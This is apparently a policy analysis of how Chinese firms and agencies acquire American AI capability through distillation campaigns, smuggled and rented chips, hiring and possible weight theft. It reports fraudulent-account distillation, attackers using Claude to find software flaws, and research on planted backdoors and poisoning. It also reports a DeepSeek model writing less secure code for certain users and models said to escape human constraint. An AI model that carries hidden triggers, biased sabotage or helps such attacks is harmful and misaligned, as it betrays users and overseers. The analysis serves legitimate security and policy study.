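A developer that distills a stronger model, called the teacher, can do more than copy its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses. The teacher can write practice problems with solutions, spell out the reasoning that leads to an answer, sort good training data from bad, and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for solving them. Grading takes a strong model when a simple program can't check the work, as when someone rewrites a large piece of software in another programming language and the grader must judge whether it still works.

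Small distillation projects need little material. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

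### The campaigns and the official accusations

The most detailed first-hand account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but it counted over 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek's exchanges included requests to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies using account and network data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

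The amount of training material in these exchanges is uncertain. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that they came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to teach its R1 reasoning model by example. Even a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as large, though CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude. The companies' shares were very unequal. DeepSeek had under 1 percent of the exchanges, which at average length would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's own set. MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion.

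The White House took up the accusation on April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told federal agencies in a memo that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

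On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what the agencies accuse each of taking:

- DeepSeek ran organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024.
- Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025.
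- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax collected written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning.
- StepFun took reasoning and coding capability in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also pointed out that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for its V3 training run leaves out the cost of data it got through distillation. They gave only a rough total for all six companies, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

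The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web rightly stresses that awareness is not direction. By that wording, the campaigns are private acts that the state tolerates, not state theft. The state still benefits from distillation. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

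### China's reply, and how much distillation explains

Chinese officials publicly rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the April memorandum groundless, and in September the embassy in Washington told CNN that talk of distillation was a "deliberate attack on China's development". In private talks in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They promised nothing specific.

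Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that developers everywhere use distillation, that its legal status is unclear, and that American companies have used similar methods on each other. All three claims are true. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, adds that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its latest product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, and the fact that distillation is common doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

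It is harder to settle whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close behind. An American official told Reuters that it is. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House committee on China jointly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk disagrees, attributing the efficiency gains of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and regarding Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating AI agents as homegrown. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

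Measuring how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model would require training the model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that no outsider has the model or the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Differences between Chinese and American models also provide little evidence. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a company's decision to spend its limited resources on commercially useful skills.

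CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behavior, arguing that firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly go to such trouble for nothing. The inference is fair but supports only a limited conclusion, because distillation costs so little. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on chips would pay for a modest improvement. The companies' persistence shows that distillation is worth more than a few million dollars to them, but not that it is the core of their work.

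### What distillation costs and what it leaves out

Distillation also takes few chips. Training a trillion-weight model on all 400 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per weight per token. That is 2 percent of the computation for the same model's main training run on 20 trillion tokens, and 1,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed could do it in about three months.

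Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation too. On these figures, the controls do little to limit a developer that only trains on collected answers. They limit reinforcement learning more, because the developer's own model must try each problem many times on the developer's own chips. CNAS argues that American data centers generate the answers, which frees Chinese chips for other uses. That saving is small, since generating the tokens takes only a third as many operations as training on them. Distillation saves much more by sparing the developer the research and training that made the teacher model capable.

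Distillation has also carried little risk so far. When developers close accounts, resellers open new ones. The companies named in February must have known they were breaking the terms of service. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, concludes that they went ahead because the consequences they expected were trivial compared with the value. The American government has since threatened sanctions. It has also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so a company that distills can no longer be sure its training data is sound.

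IAPS notes that even without such tampering, a teacher's answers sometimes fit badly with what the other model has already learned and don't improve it. The teacher may also refuse dangerous requests or hide its reasoning, whereas a thief with the weights could see the full reasoning and train away the refusals. Every question to the teacher also passes through an American company's servers, so an intelligence service could not use the teacher on its own secret material without revealing some of it.

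Timing is the larger limitation, because a company can distill a model only after the developer gives outsiders access. It can't distill the unreleased models that a thief could take. But holding a single model back doesn't necessarily preserve its lead. Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026. By September, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at a comparable level. Zhipu could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview on a large scale, but it could have copied similar capabilities from another model. CNAS mentions GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos as a model with cyber capabilities worth copying, and the three agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling GPT-5.5, among other models.

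### Smuggled chips

Smuggling puts chips in China that can both train and run models, which distillation can't do. In the largest American chip-smuggling case, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. The $2.5 billion figure that news reports usually give for the scheme is what a company in Southeast Asia spent on servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. One of the three men, a broker, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has not, and the third man is a fugitive.

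The same month, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes two earlier cases. In one, investigators broke up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s under an invented brand name. In the other, prosecutors charged three people with trying to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through front companies in Thailand.

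The servers in that last case cost about $227,000 each. If each held eight chips, the $510 million shipment moved about 18,000 chips in roughly three weeks, nearly as many as the flaw-finding team in the worked example could use. If every server had arrived, all four cases together would total about 110,000 chips. Estimates of China's smuggled stock range from 450,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the smuggling has probably never led to a court case.

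Brokers and company owners who smuggle chips bear the legal risk, up to 20 years in an American prison, while their customers in China pay the unofficial market's inflated prices. According to the House Select Committee, a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips despite the export ban, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The company has continued to operate openly. But smuggling can't close the gap in computing power, because even the higher estimate of the total smuggled stock is less than 3 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 alone.

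### Rented chips and hired engineers

Renting chips gave Chinese companies comparable access without false labels. The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance used about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. The project was apparently legal, and its value was roughly what the company in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Alibaba also trained models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

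A company that rents chips can lose access to them whenever the American government changes the rules, as it did in November 2026. Rented chips are also of little use to the company's own government for running stolen weights, because it could hardly trust a foreign data center with the weights.

Recruitment supplies know-how instead of chips. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that about 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Many work for American companies, and Chinese companies can lawfully hire them back. But an engineer can't memorize a trillion model weights, and some of what they know about running tens of thousands of Nvidia chips won't apply to Huawei's.

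The Chinese government also tries to keep talent and companies from leaving. Manus, a Chinese startup that built AI agents on American models, moved its headquarters to Singapore and in December 2025 agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. The government barred Manus's founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 it ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. These actions show that it values people who know how to build AI, but it used its own law to keep them, which carries none of the risks of espionage.

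### Chips and research at home

China's most expensive route is to make its own chips and do its own research. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that the government has put nearly $100 billion into a fund for its chip industry since 2014. In 2025 it announced another $8.5 billion for young AI companies. It also funds laboratories where engineers from Alibaba and ByteDance work with state-funded researchers. Domestic research carries no diplomatic risk, and foreign governments cannot switch off chips made in China.

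Even China's domestic chipmaking has depended on foreign supply. The House Select Committee reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced nearly three million components for a Chinese design company that passed them on to Huawei, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported tools, rented chips and extracted capabilities. That may have been true in 2025, but it becomes less true with each year of domestic investment. Huawei's chips are also the best suited to a secret program, because no American supplier or foreign company renting out chips knows where they are.

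### Sun's feedback loop

Sun, a policy analyst at Yale, argues that chip controls strengthen the very behavior they are supposed to frustrate. The argument starts from two features of Chinese policy. Every company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must register with the government, and 748 services had done so by the end of 2025. Local governments also refund part of companies' computing costs, with a higher rate for domestic chips. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent for domestic chips and 30 percent for others, and Hangzhou refunds 30 and 20 percent. Sun then describes a loop in four steps:

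1. American controls reduce the supply of advanced foreign chips.
2. Chinese companies come to depend more on domestic computing, which the state subsidizes and partly allocates.
3. That dependence gives them more reason to follow the government's priorities, without anyone having to order them to.
4. To reach the performance that brings further state support, they acquire capability by every available route, including distillation.

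Distillation then leads to calls in Washington for tighter controls, and the loop starts again.

The vouchers in Sun's examples look too small to drive the largest companies' choice of chips. The Beijing zone pays a company at most 20 million yuan, about $3 million, and its annual budget is five times that. By one estimate, DeepSeek's spending on servers is around $1.6 billion. The higher refund rate for domestic chips also makes little difference. If a job cost 100 yuan on either kind of chip, the refund would cut that to 60 yuan on domestic chips and 70 on foreign ones. But the House Select Committee cites an estimate that Huawei's 910C costs nearly three times as much per unit of performance as the B30A, a Blackwell chip considered for sale to China. At that ratio, the job would still cost about 180 yuan on domestic chips after the refund. Companies turn to Huawei because Nvidia chips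 are scarce, and would buy from Nvidia if they were free to.

The leading developers receive larger sums in other ways. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help them bear heavy losses, so they may well depend on the state much as Sun supposes. The fourth step remains the least supported. The vouchers refund spending on computing regardless of how good a model is, and a company without state money would also want a better model because its customers would want one.

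Sun acknowledges a simpler explanation, that companies distill American models because the models are easy to reach, and leaves the question open. The evidence favors this simpler explanation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. Shenzhen didn't hand out its first vouchers until March 2025. Google has also reported distillation of its Gemini models from outside China. Anthropic and others block access from China, but resellers have made it easy to get. The House Select Committee found listings for Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, with 50,000 transactions.

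Sun's loop would run whatever first led companies to distill, but the cause matters a good deal for policy. If the main cause is easy access, companies would keep distilling even if the United States sold China all the chips it wanted, and tighter chip controls would increase distillation only modestly.

Sun says the loop holds only while domestic computing is good enough to produce competitive models. If the gap between Chinese and foreign chips became unbridgeable, companies would fail to meet the state's goals however willing they were, and the incentive would break down. Sun thinks China has not reached that point, because training a frontier model takes only a small part of a country's computing power.

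The motive to steal weights would be strongest at that limit. A state whose companies could no longer keep up would be far behind, but it would still have enough chips to run a stolen model for its intelligence services. Sun's four-step argument is about companies, though, and doesn't involve intelligence services.

### When a route closes

Sun expects demand for capability to shift to other sources when the United States cuts one off. Companies have behaved that way in two cases, each time turning to an alternative that didn't require theft. Tobin reports that when OpenAI blocked China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open models, at first mostly Meta's, and within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had strong open models of their own. When the United States restricted chip exports, companies rented the same chips in Malaysia.

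For a company, stealing weights is a poor substitute for distillation. A developer that publishes its weights, as Moonshot does, would be publishing evidence of the theft. One that kept a stolen model private would still have to let customers use it, which could expose the theft. Theft would also carry much heavier penalties than a breach of contract. Chinese developers seem to care about legal limits. According to one of Reuters' sources, they have asked the industry ministry how far they may go in collecting foreign models' outputs.

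An intelligence service works on targets its government sets, so it doesn't automatically turn to theft when another route closes. The government may want a model whether or not its companies can still distill one, but closing a route changes how much a stolen model is worth. If blocking distillation added two months to a four-month lead, the theft would be worth 50% more for a use that needs few chips. Blocking smuggling would have the same effect as any other cut in chip supply, making theft more attractive for uses that need few chips and possibly less attractive for those that need many.

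Distillation is also linked to theft more directly, because a stolen model makes an excellent teacher. The thief can ask it anything, in any quantity, and see all its reasoning. Generating 400 billion tokens from a trillion-weight model would take about a month on 1,000 H100s. A state could then pass the answers to its companies to train models of their own. Because these models would have different weights, the companies could publish them with less fear that the original developer would recognize its work. This would solve part of the secrecy problem that otherwise limits a stolen model to small uses. A state gains little from stealing a teacher now, since its companies can get most of the same benefit by querying American models through resellers, but it would gain much more if they lost that access.

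For now, Chinese companies' access to American models is hard to cut off. Ordinary Chinese users who want Claude for everyday work help pay for the resellers, as Lawfare reports, and their requests hide the ones meant for training. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published the result, others can learn from the published model instead. American developers can make distillation slower and less reliable, which would lengthen their lead somewhat. They could stop direct distillation of their best models entirely only by not selling access to them, and then the Chinese government could get a copy only by stealing one.

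## Military and intelligence reasons for China to steal a model

If the United States sold China every chip it wanted, Chinese companies could train better models and would gain less from stolen ones. China's armed forces and intelligence services would still have reasons to break into an American AI company. They might want to use a model to attack computer networks, or to find out what a rival's unreleased model can do. They might also want to learn about software flaws and encryption weaknesses the company has discovered. China's leaders might fear that American AI will get so far ahead that China can never catch up.

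On April 30, 2026, Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn 2026). Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said this was changing for three reasons: the best models had begun to give their users a tactical advantage, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, and AI companies had built up a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws.

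### Network attacks the developer can't watch

Lohn illustrates the tactical advantage with XBow, a company whose AI system topped a bug bounty program's leaderboard in 2025, finding more flaws than any human. Such programs pay outsiders to report software flaws. Chinese hackers have used American models for similar work. One attacker, using Anthropic's models, linked about twenty AI systems with different tasks. The attacker's tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

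An intelligence service that can reach Claude through a reseller already has access to the model, but Anthropic could see what it was doing, and the service would rather not reveal its targets to an American company. Running a stolen copy would keep that activity hidden from Anthropic, and even a large team would need few chips to do it.

Chinese open-weight models offer the same privacy for free, and on some tests they match American ones. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the state of AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind in October. An official in Beijing who trusted Zhou's account of a steadily narrowing gap would see less reason to steal a model than one who trusted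 Epoch AI's index.

Intelligence services also want AI to read secret documents, which they can't send to a foreign company. American agencies do this with models on servers cut off from the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. But in July 2025 an OpenAI executive in charge of partnerships with these agencies said adoption wasn't yet where it should be. Many agencies insisted on building their own software around the models, which often left them far behind the public versions. If Chinese agencies are as slow, a four-month lead could run out before most analysts had used the stolen model. A domestic open-weight model would serve them nearly as well, so document analysis is a much weaker motive than cyber operations.

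### What withholding a model does

China could learn a fair amount about what Mythos can do without stealing it, though Lohn argues that theft would be the only way because Anthropic did not let the public try the model. AISI's published tests gave outsiders a rough idea of the jump in cyber ability in the spring of 2026. Anthropic also gave some organizations early access through Project Glasswing, and a spy inside one of them could learn a good deal without access to the weights. Internal test reports would contain much of the same information, and they are much smaller than a terabyte of weights.

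A Chinese agency could not learn from any of these sources which flaws the model could find in China's own power grids and telephone networks. It would need to run the model to find out. The motive is partly defensive, since the agency could then have the flaws repaired before American intelligence exploited them.

Withholding a model also lengthens the lead a thief would get. A thief who took Mythos Preview in the spring would have had roughly five months before Zhipu's open model proved comparable at building exploits. If Anthropic had sold access instead, distillation would probably have shortened that lead, and Chinese agencies could have tested the model through resellers.

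Withholding a model can still be the safer choice. If a theft had a 20 percent chance of success, there would be an 80 percent chance that China would not gain the model's abilities until its own companies caught up. A general release would give those abilities to criminals as well as China. But a developer that withholds a dangerous model needs better security than one that sells access to it, because a stolen copy would be worth more to the thief.

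### Lists of flaws and weaknesses in encryption

A thief inside an AI company's network might take a list of unrepaired software flaws instead of the model's weights, because the list is a small file and requires no chips to use. Lohn says some software maintainers had closed their bug bounty programs because they could not keep up with the reports, and that Anthropic had not released its full list because the number of flaws overwhelmed it too. Installing a repair is often harder than writing it, because operators can't always restart the machines that need it and some repairs crash them.

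Such a list of flaws could therefore still be useful after other models have caught up with the one that produced it. If maintainers fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws every month, 53 percent would still be open after six months, when an open-weight model might already have matched the one that found them. But China would learn of some flaws without stealing anything, because attackers can often work out a flaw from the published fix and use it against anyone slow to install the update. Lohn warns that AI shortens the time this takes.

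Discoveries about encryption are even easier to steal, because the important part may be only a few pages of mathematics. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

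A spy agency could use these findings even after everyone has switched to the new standards, because better encryption doesn't protect old messages that someone has already recorded. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A British cybersecurity official estimated that 70 percent of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so an eavesdropper could still usefully store the other 30 percent.

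Chips may matter more for breaking encryption than for finding flaws. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios report, says AI companies told the government they could not yet break current encryption but might be close to doing so with enough computing power. If "enough" means hundreds of thousands of chips, American companies could break encryption on a scale that China would struggle to match. Neither the companies nor the government has published a figure.

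The US government and the companies reportedly disagree about whether the cryptography research should continue. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend the research, and both appear to be continuing it. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave the work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. With small teams, fewer people could leak a discovery or give a spy access. The companies answer that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, a theft would give China the weaknesses only months before its own researchers found them. The announcement may already have shortened that time, because every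 other laboratory now knows there are weaknesses to find.

### What Chinese officials write about American models

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police and would be the agency most likely to steal a model. On September 13, 2026, Chen published an article in the magazine of China's internet regulator that cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. According to Martin, the article left out China's own offensive operations, which the government routinely denies.

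Chen called AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers, according to Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He wrote that the side whose algorithms are more accurate at perception, judgment and strikes will take the initiative on the battlefield, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA*. He also complained that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls and build closed systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concludes in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing sees foreign models as an active threat and approaches AI safety talks as a rival.

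The article is good evidence that China's intelligence chief knows which withheld models matter and considers them dangerous, but poor evidence that China plans to steal them. Chen was writing for officials and regulators, put the danger to Communist Party rule first, and mostly wanted tighter supervision at home. A minister who had ordered a theft would be very unlikely to hint at it in a magazine, so the lack of any hint isn't evidence against a plan either.

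Two months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further on the dangers of AI itself. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls, and says such behavior has eroded trust and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

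China watchers disagree about how much weight to give the essay. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, but it describes an intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone rather than a prize for the country that gets there first. A government that shared this view would badly want to know how close American companies were to one, but it would have less reason to run a stolen copy of the dangerous model.

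### Whether China is in the same race

The strongest argument against expecting a Chinese campaign to steal weights is that the Chinese government doesn't especially want the most capable model. According to Lohn, American companies are racing toward AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, regardless of cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, similarly told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and want to make the chips for it at home. Chan says they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

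China's spending and policy both fit this account. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A key target of China's new $138 billion venture fund is AI for robots and other physical machines. The government has also held back imports of H200s that Chinese companies wanted. Even Chen, whose article dwells on rivalry, tells officials to rely on China's own efforts and emphasize applications.

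On the other side, Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the same committee hearing that the two countries are in a race that will probably decide the century. Alperovitch expects AI systems to start meaningfully speeding up their own improvement, after which the country that got there first might extend its lead forever. The testimony covers chips, smuggling and distillation, but not the theft of weights.

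In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues that China's state-backed campaign to steal American AI will escalate because China lacks the capital, talent and chips to win fairly. Mahmood considers stolen weights in some respects a more acute danger than stolen trade secrets, because a thief could put weights to military use at once, whereas trade secrets take further work. Mahmood also cites the American intelligence community's judgment that China hopes to dominate AI worldwide by 2030.

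Some of Mahmood's evidence for a campaign is weak. Mahmood suspects distillation because Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind American ones. A steady shortage of chips would also produce this lag, as long as Chinese companies' computing power grew as fast as their rivals'. Mahmood's statement that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights comes from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, but such a belief isn't a documented case. If China regularly stole weights and passed them to its companies, their models should be closer to the frontier than they are. China could be keeping stolen weights for its spies, but then the performance of its public models can't serve as evidence.

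Chan is more convincing about what the Chinese government wants for the economy, but China could still have reasons to steal a model. Chan also says China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defense. Those agencies could want a copy of Mythos even if the economic planners were content with cheap models for factories. Chan attributes the planners' preference partly to the shortage of chips and money, so China might care more about having the best model if it had plenty of both. Lohn, who also describes a different race, calls China's incentives to steal American AI mixed.

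A theft could serve the strategy of reaching more users. Lohn says it would help Chinese industry while undercutting American companies' markets and influence. Chinese companies already give away models that major American businesses run on their own servers. If a state trained the next free model on a stolen model's outputs, that free model would take customers from the company whose model was stolen.

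### Distrust of a stolen model

China has reasons to distrust any American model, including one it has stolen. A model's output can reflect its developer's political views, which matters to a government that regulates AI output. A model can also contain a hidden trigger, or backdoor, that changes its behavior when certain words or circumstances appear. Lohn notes that researchers have planted triggers with as few as 250 documents in the training data. Mahmood adds that this worked on models with up to 13 billion weights and the number of documents needed did not grow with model size. Other research found that training intended to remove a backdoor can instead make it harder to detect.

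Lohn thinks Chinese officials have noticed two more specific warnings. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told that its user was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models meant to copy the company's product, which might reasonably lead a thief to suspect that Anthropic had prepared other countermeasures.

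Distrust of a stolen American model would discourage Chinese officials from large and sensitive uses, but it would do little to deter a cyber unit from stealing one. Officials would be reckless to let the model write software for the army or advise on a crisis, because a deliberate error could look like bad luck. They could much more safely run it on an isolated machine to find software flaws, since an engineer can test each flaw before anyone relies on it. The model might still have been trained to overlook flaws in American software without the engineer ever knowing, but that would make the theft less useful rather than dangerous.

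### Who would order a theft, and who would get the model

The organization that stole a model could also use it for its own cyber operations. The Ministry of State Security, which collects foreign intelligence, could run a stolen model on its own chips without telling any company. Chinese agencies may also be preparing to use AI in cyber operations. Martin cites leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' critical infrastructure, which might also be used to train AI for such attacks.

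A theft meant to help the AI industry would involve more people than one meant for military or intelligence use. Someone senior would have to decide which company received the weights, and its rivals would want them too. The company's engineers would probably learn that the weights were stolen, and some of them might later change jobs or move abroad.

Alperovitch points out that the Chinese state can compel any company in the country to cooperate with the military and intelligence services, so a company could hardly refuse to help with a theft. But Chinese law doesn't require an intelligence service to give companies what it steals, and services usually guard their sources. A service might share methods more readily than weights, because a company could plausibly say it had discovered a method itself.

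Mahmood thinks the Chinese government might eventually bring computing power and researchers together under state control, partly because the country's stock of computing power is small and scattered across many organizations. Intelligence officers would then have one customer that held most of the country's chips and could tell them exactly what it needed. China subsidizes power and computing, but it is still a long way from having a single national laboratory, and its companies compete fiercely. Until that changes, theft for a spy agency's own use looks considerably more likely than theft for a company.

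### The fear of a decisive advantage

The most extreme motive would be to stop the United States from gaining an advantage that China could never reverse. Such an advantage would depend on AI speeding up its own development, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains how that might happen. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Once AI systems can do the same work, a developer can run many copies at once and add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those copies would help build better successors, which might compress years of progress into months. In August 2026, AI systems did 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent earlier in the year.

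Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask what rivals would do if they believed such a process would soon produce superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. Their argument has three steps:

1. Supporters of an American race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that, its abilities would have to rise very fast, and it would have to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
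2. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival that understood it would then see the American project as a threat to its existence, and would have good reason to spy on the project or even attack it before it succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman name three exceptions: the rival may not grasp what is at stake, the project may stay secret, or the rival may think it can win. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. China's awareness is harder to judge. The idea has appeared in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully. jacquesthibs thinks, however, that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when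 Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If Beijing thinks the warnings are a ploy to slow China down, it won't steal a model to prevent the dangers they describe.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. To illustrate the difference with made-up payoffs, suppose a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If r is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4r on average and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), or r + 2, so holding back is better when r is above two-thirds. If the 4 and the 3 were swapped, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better at any value of r.

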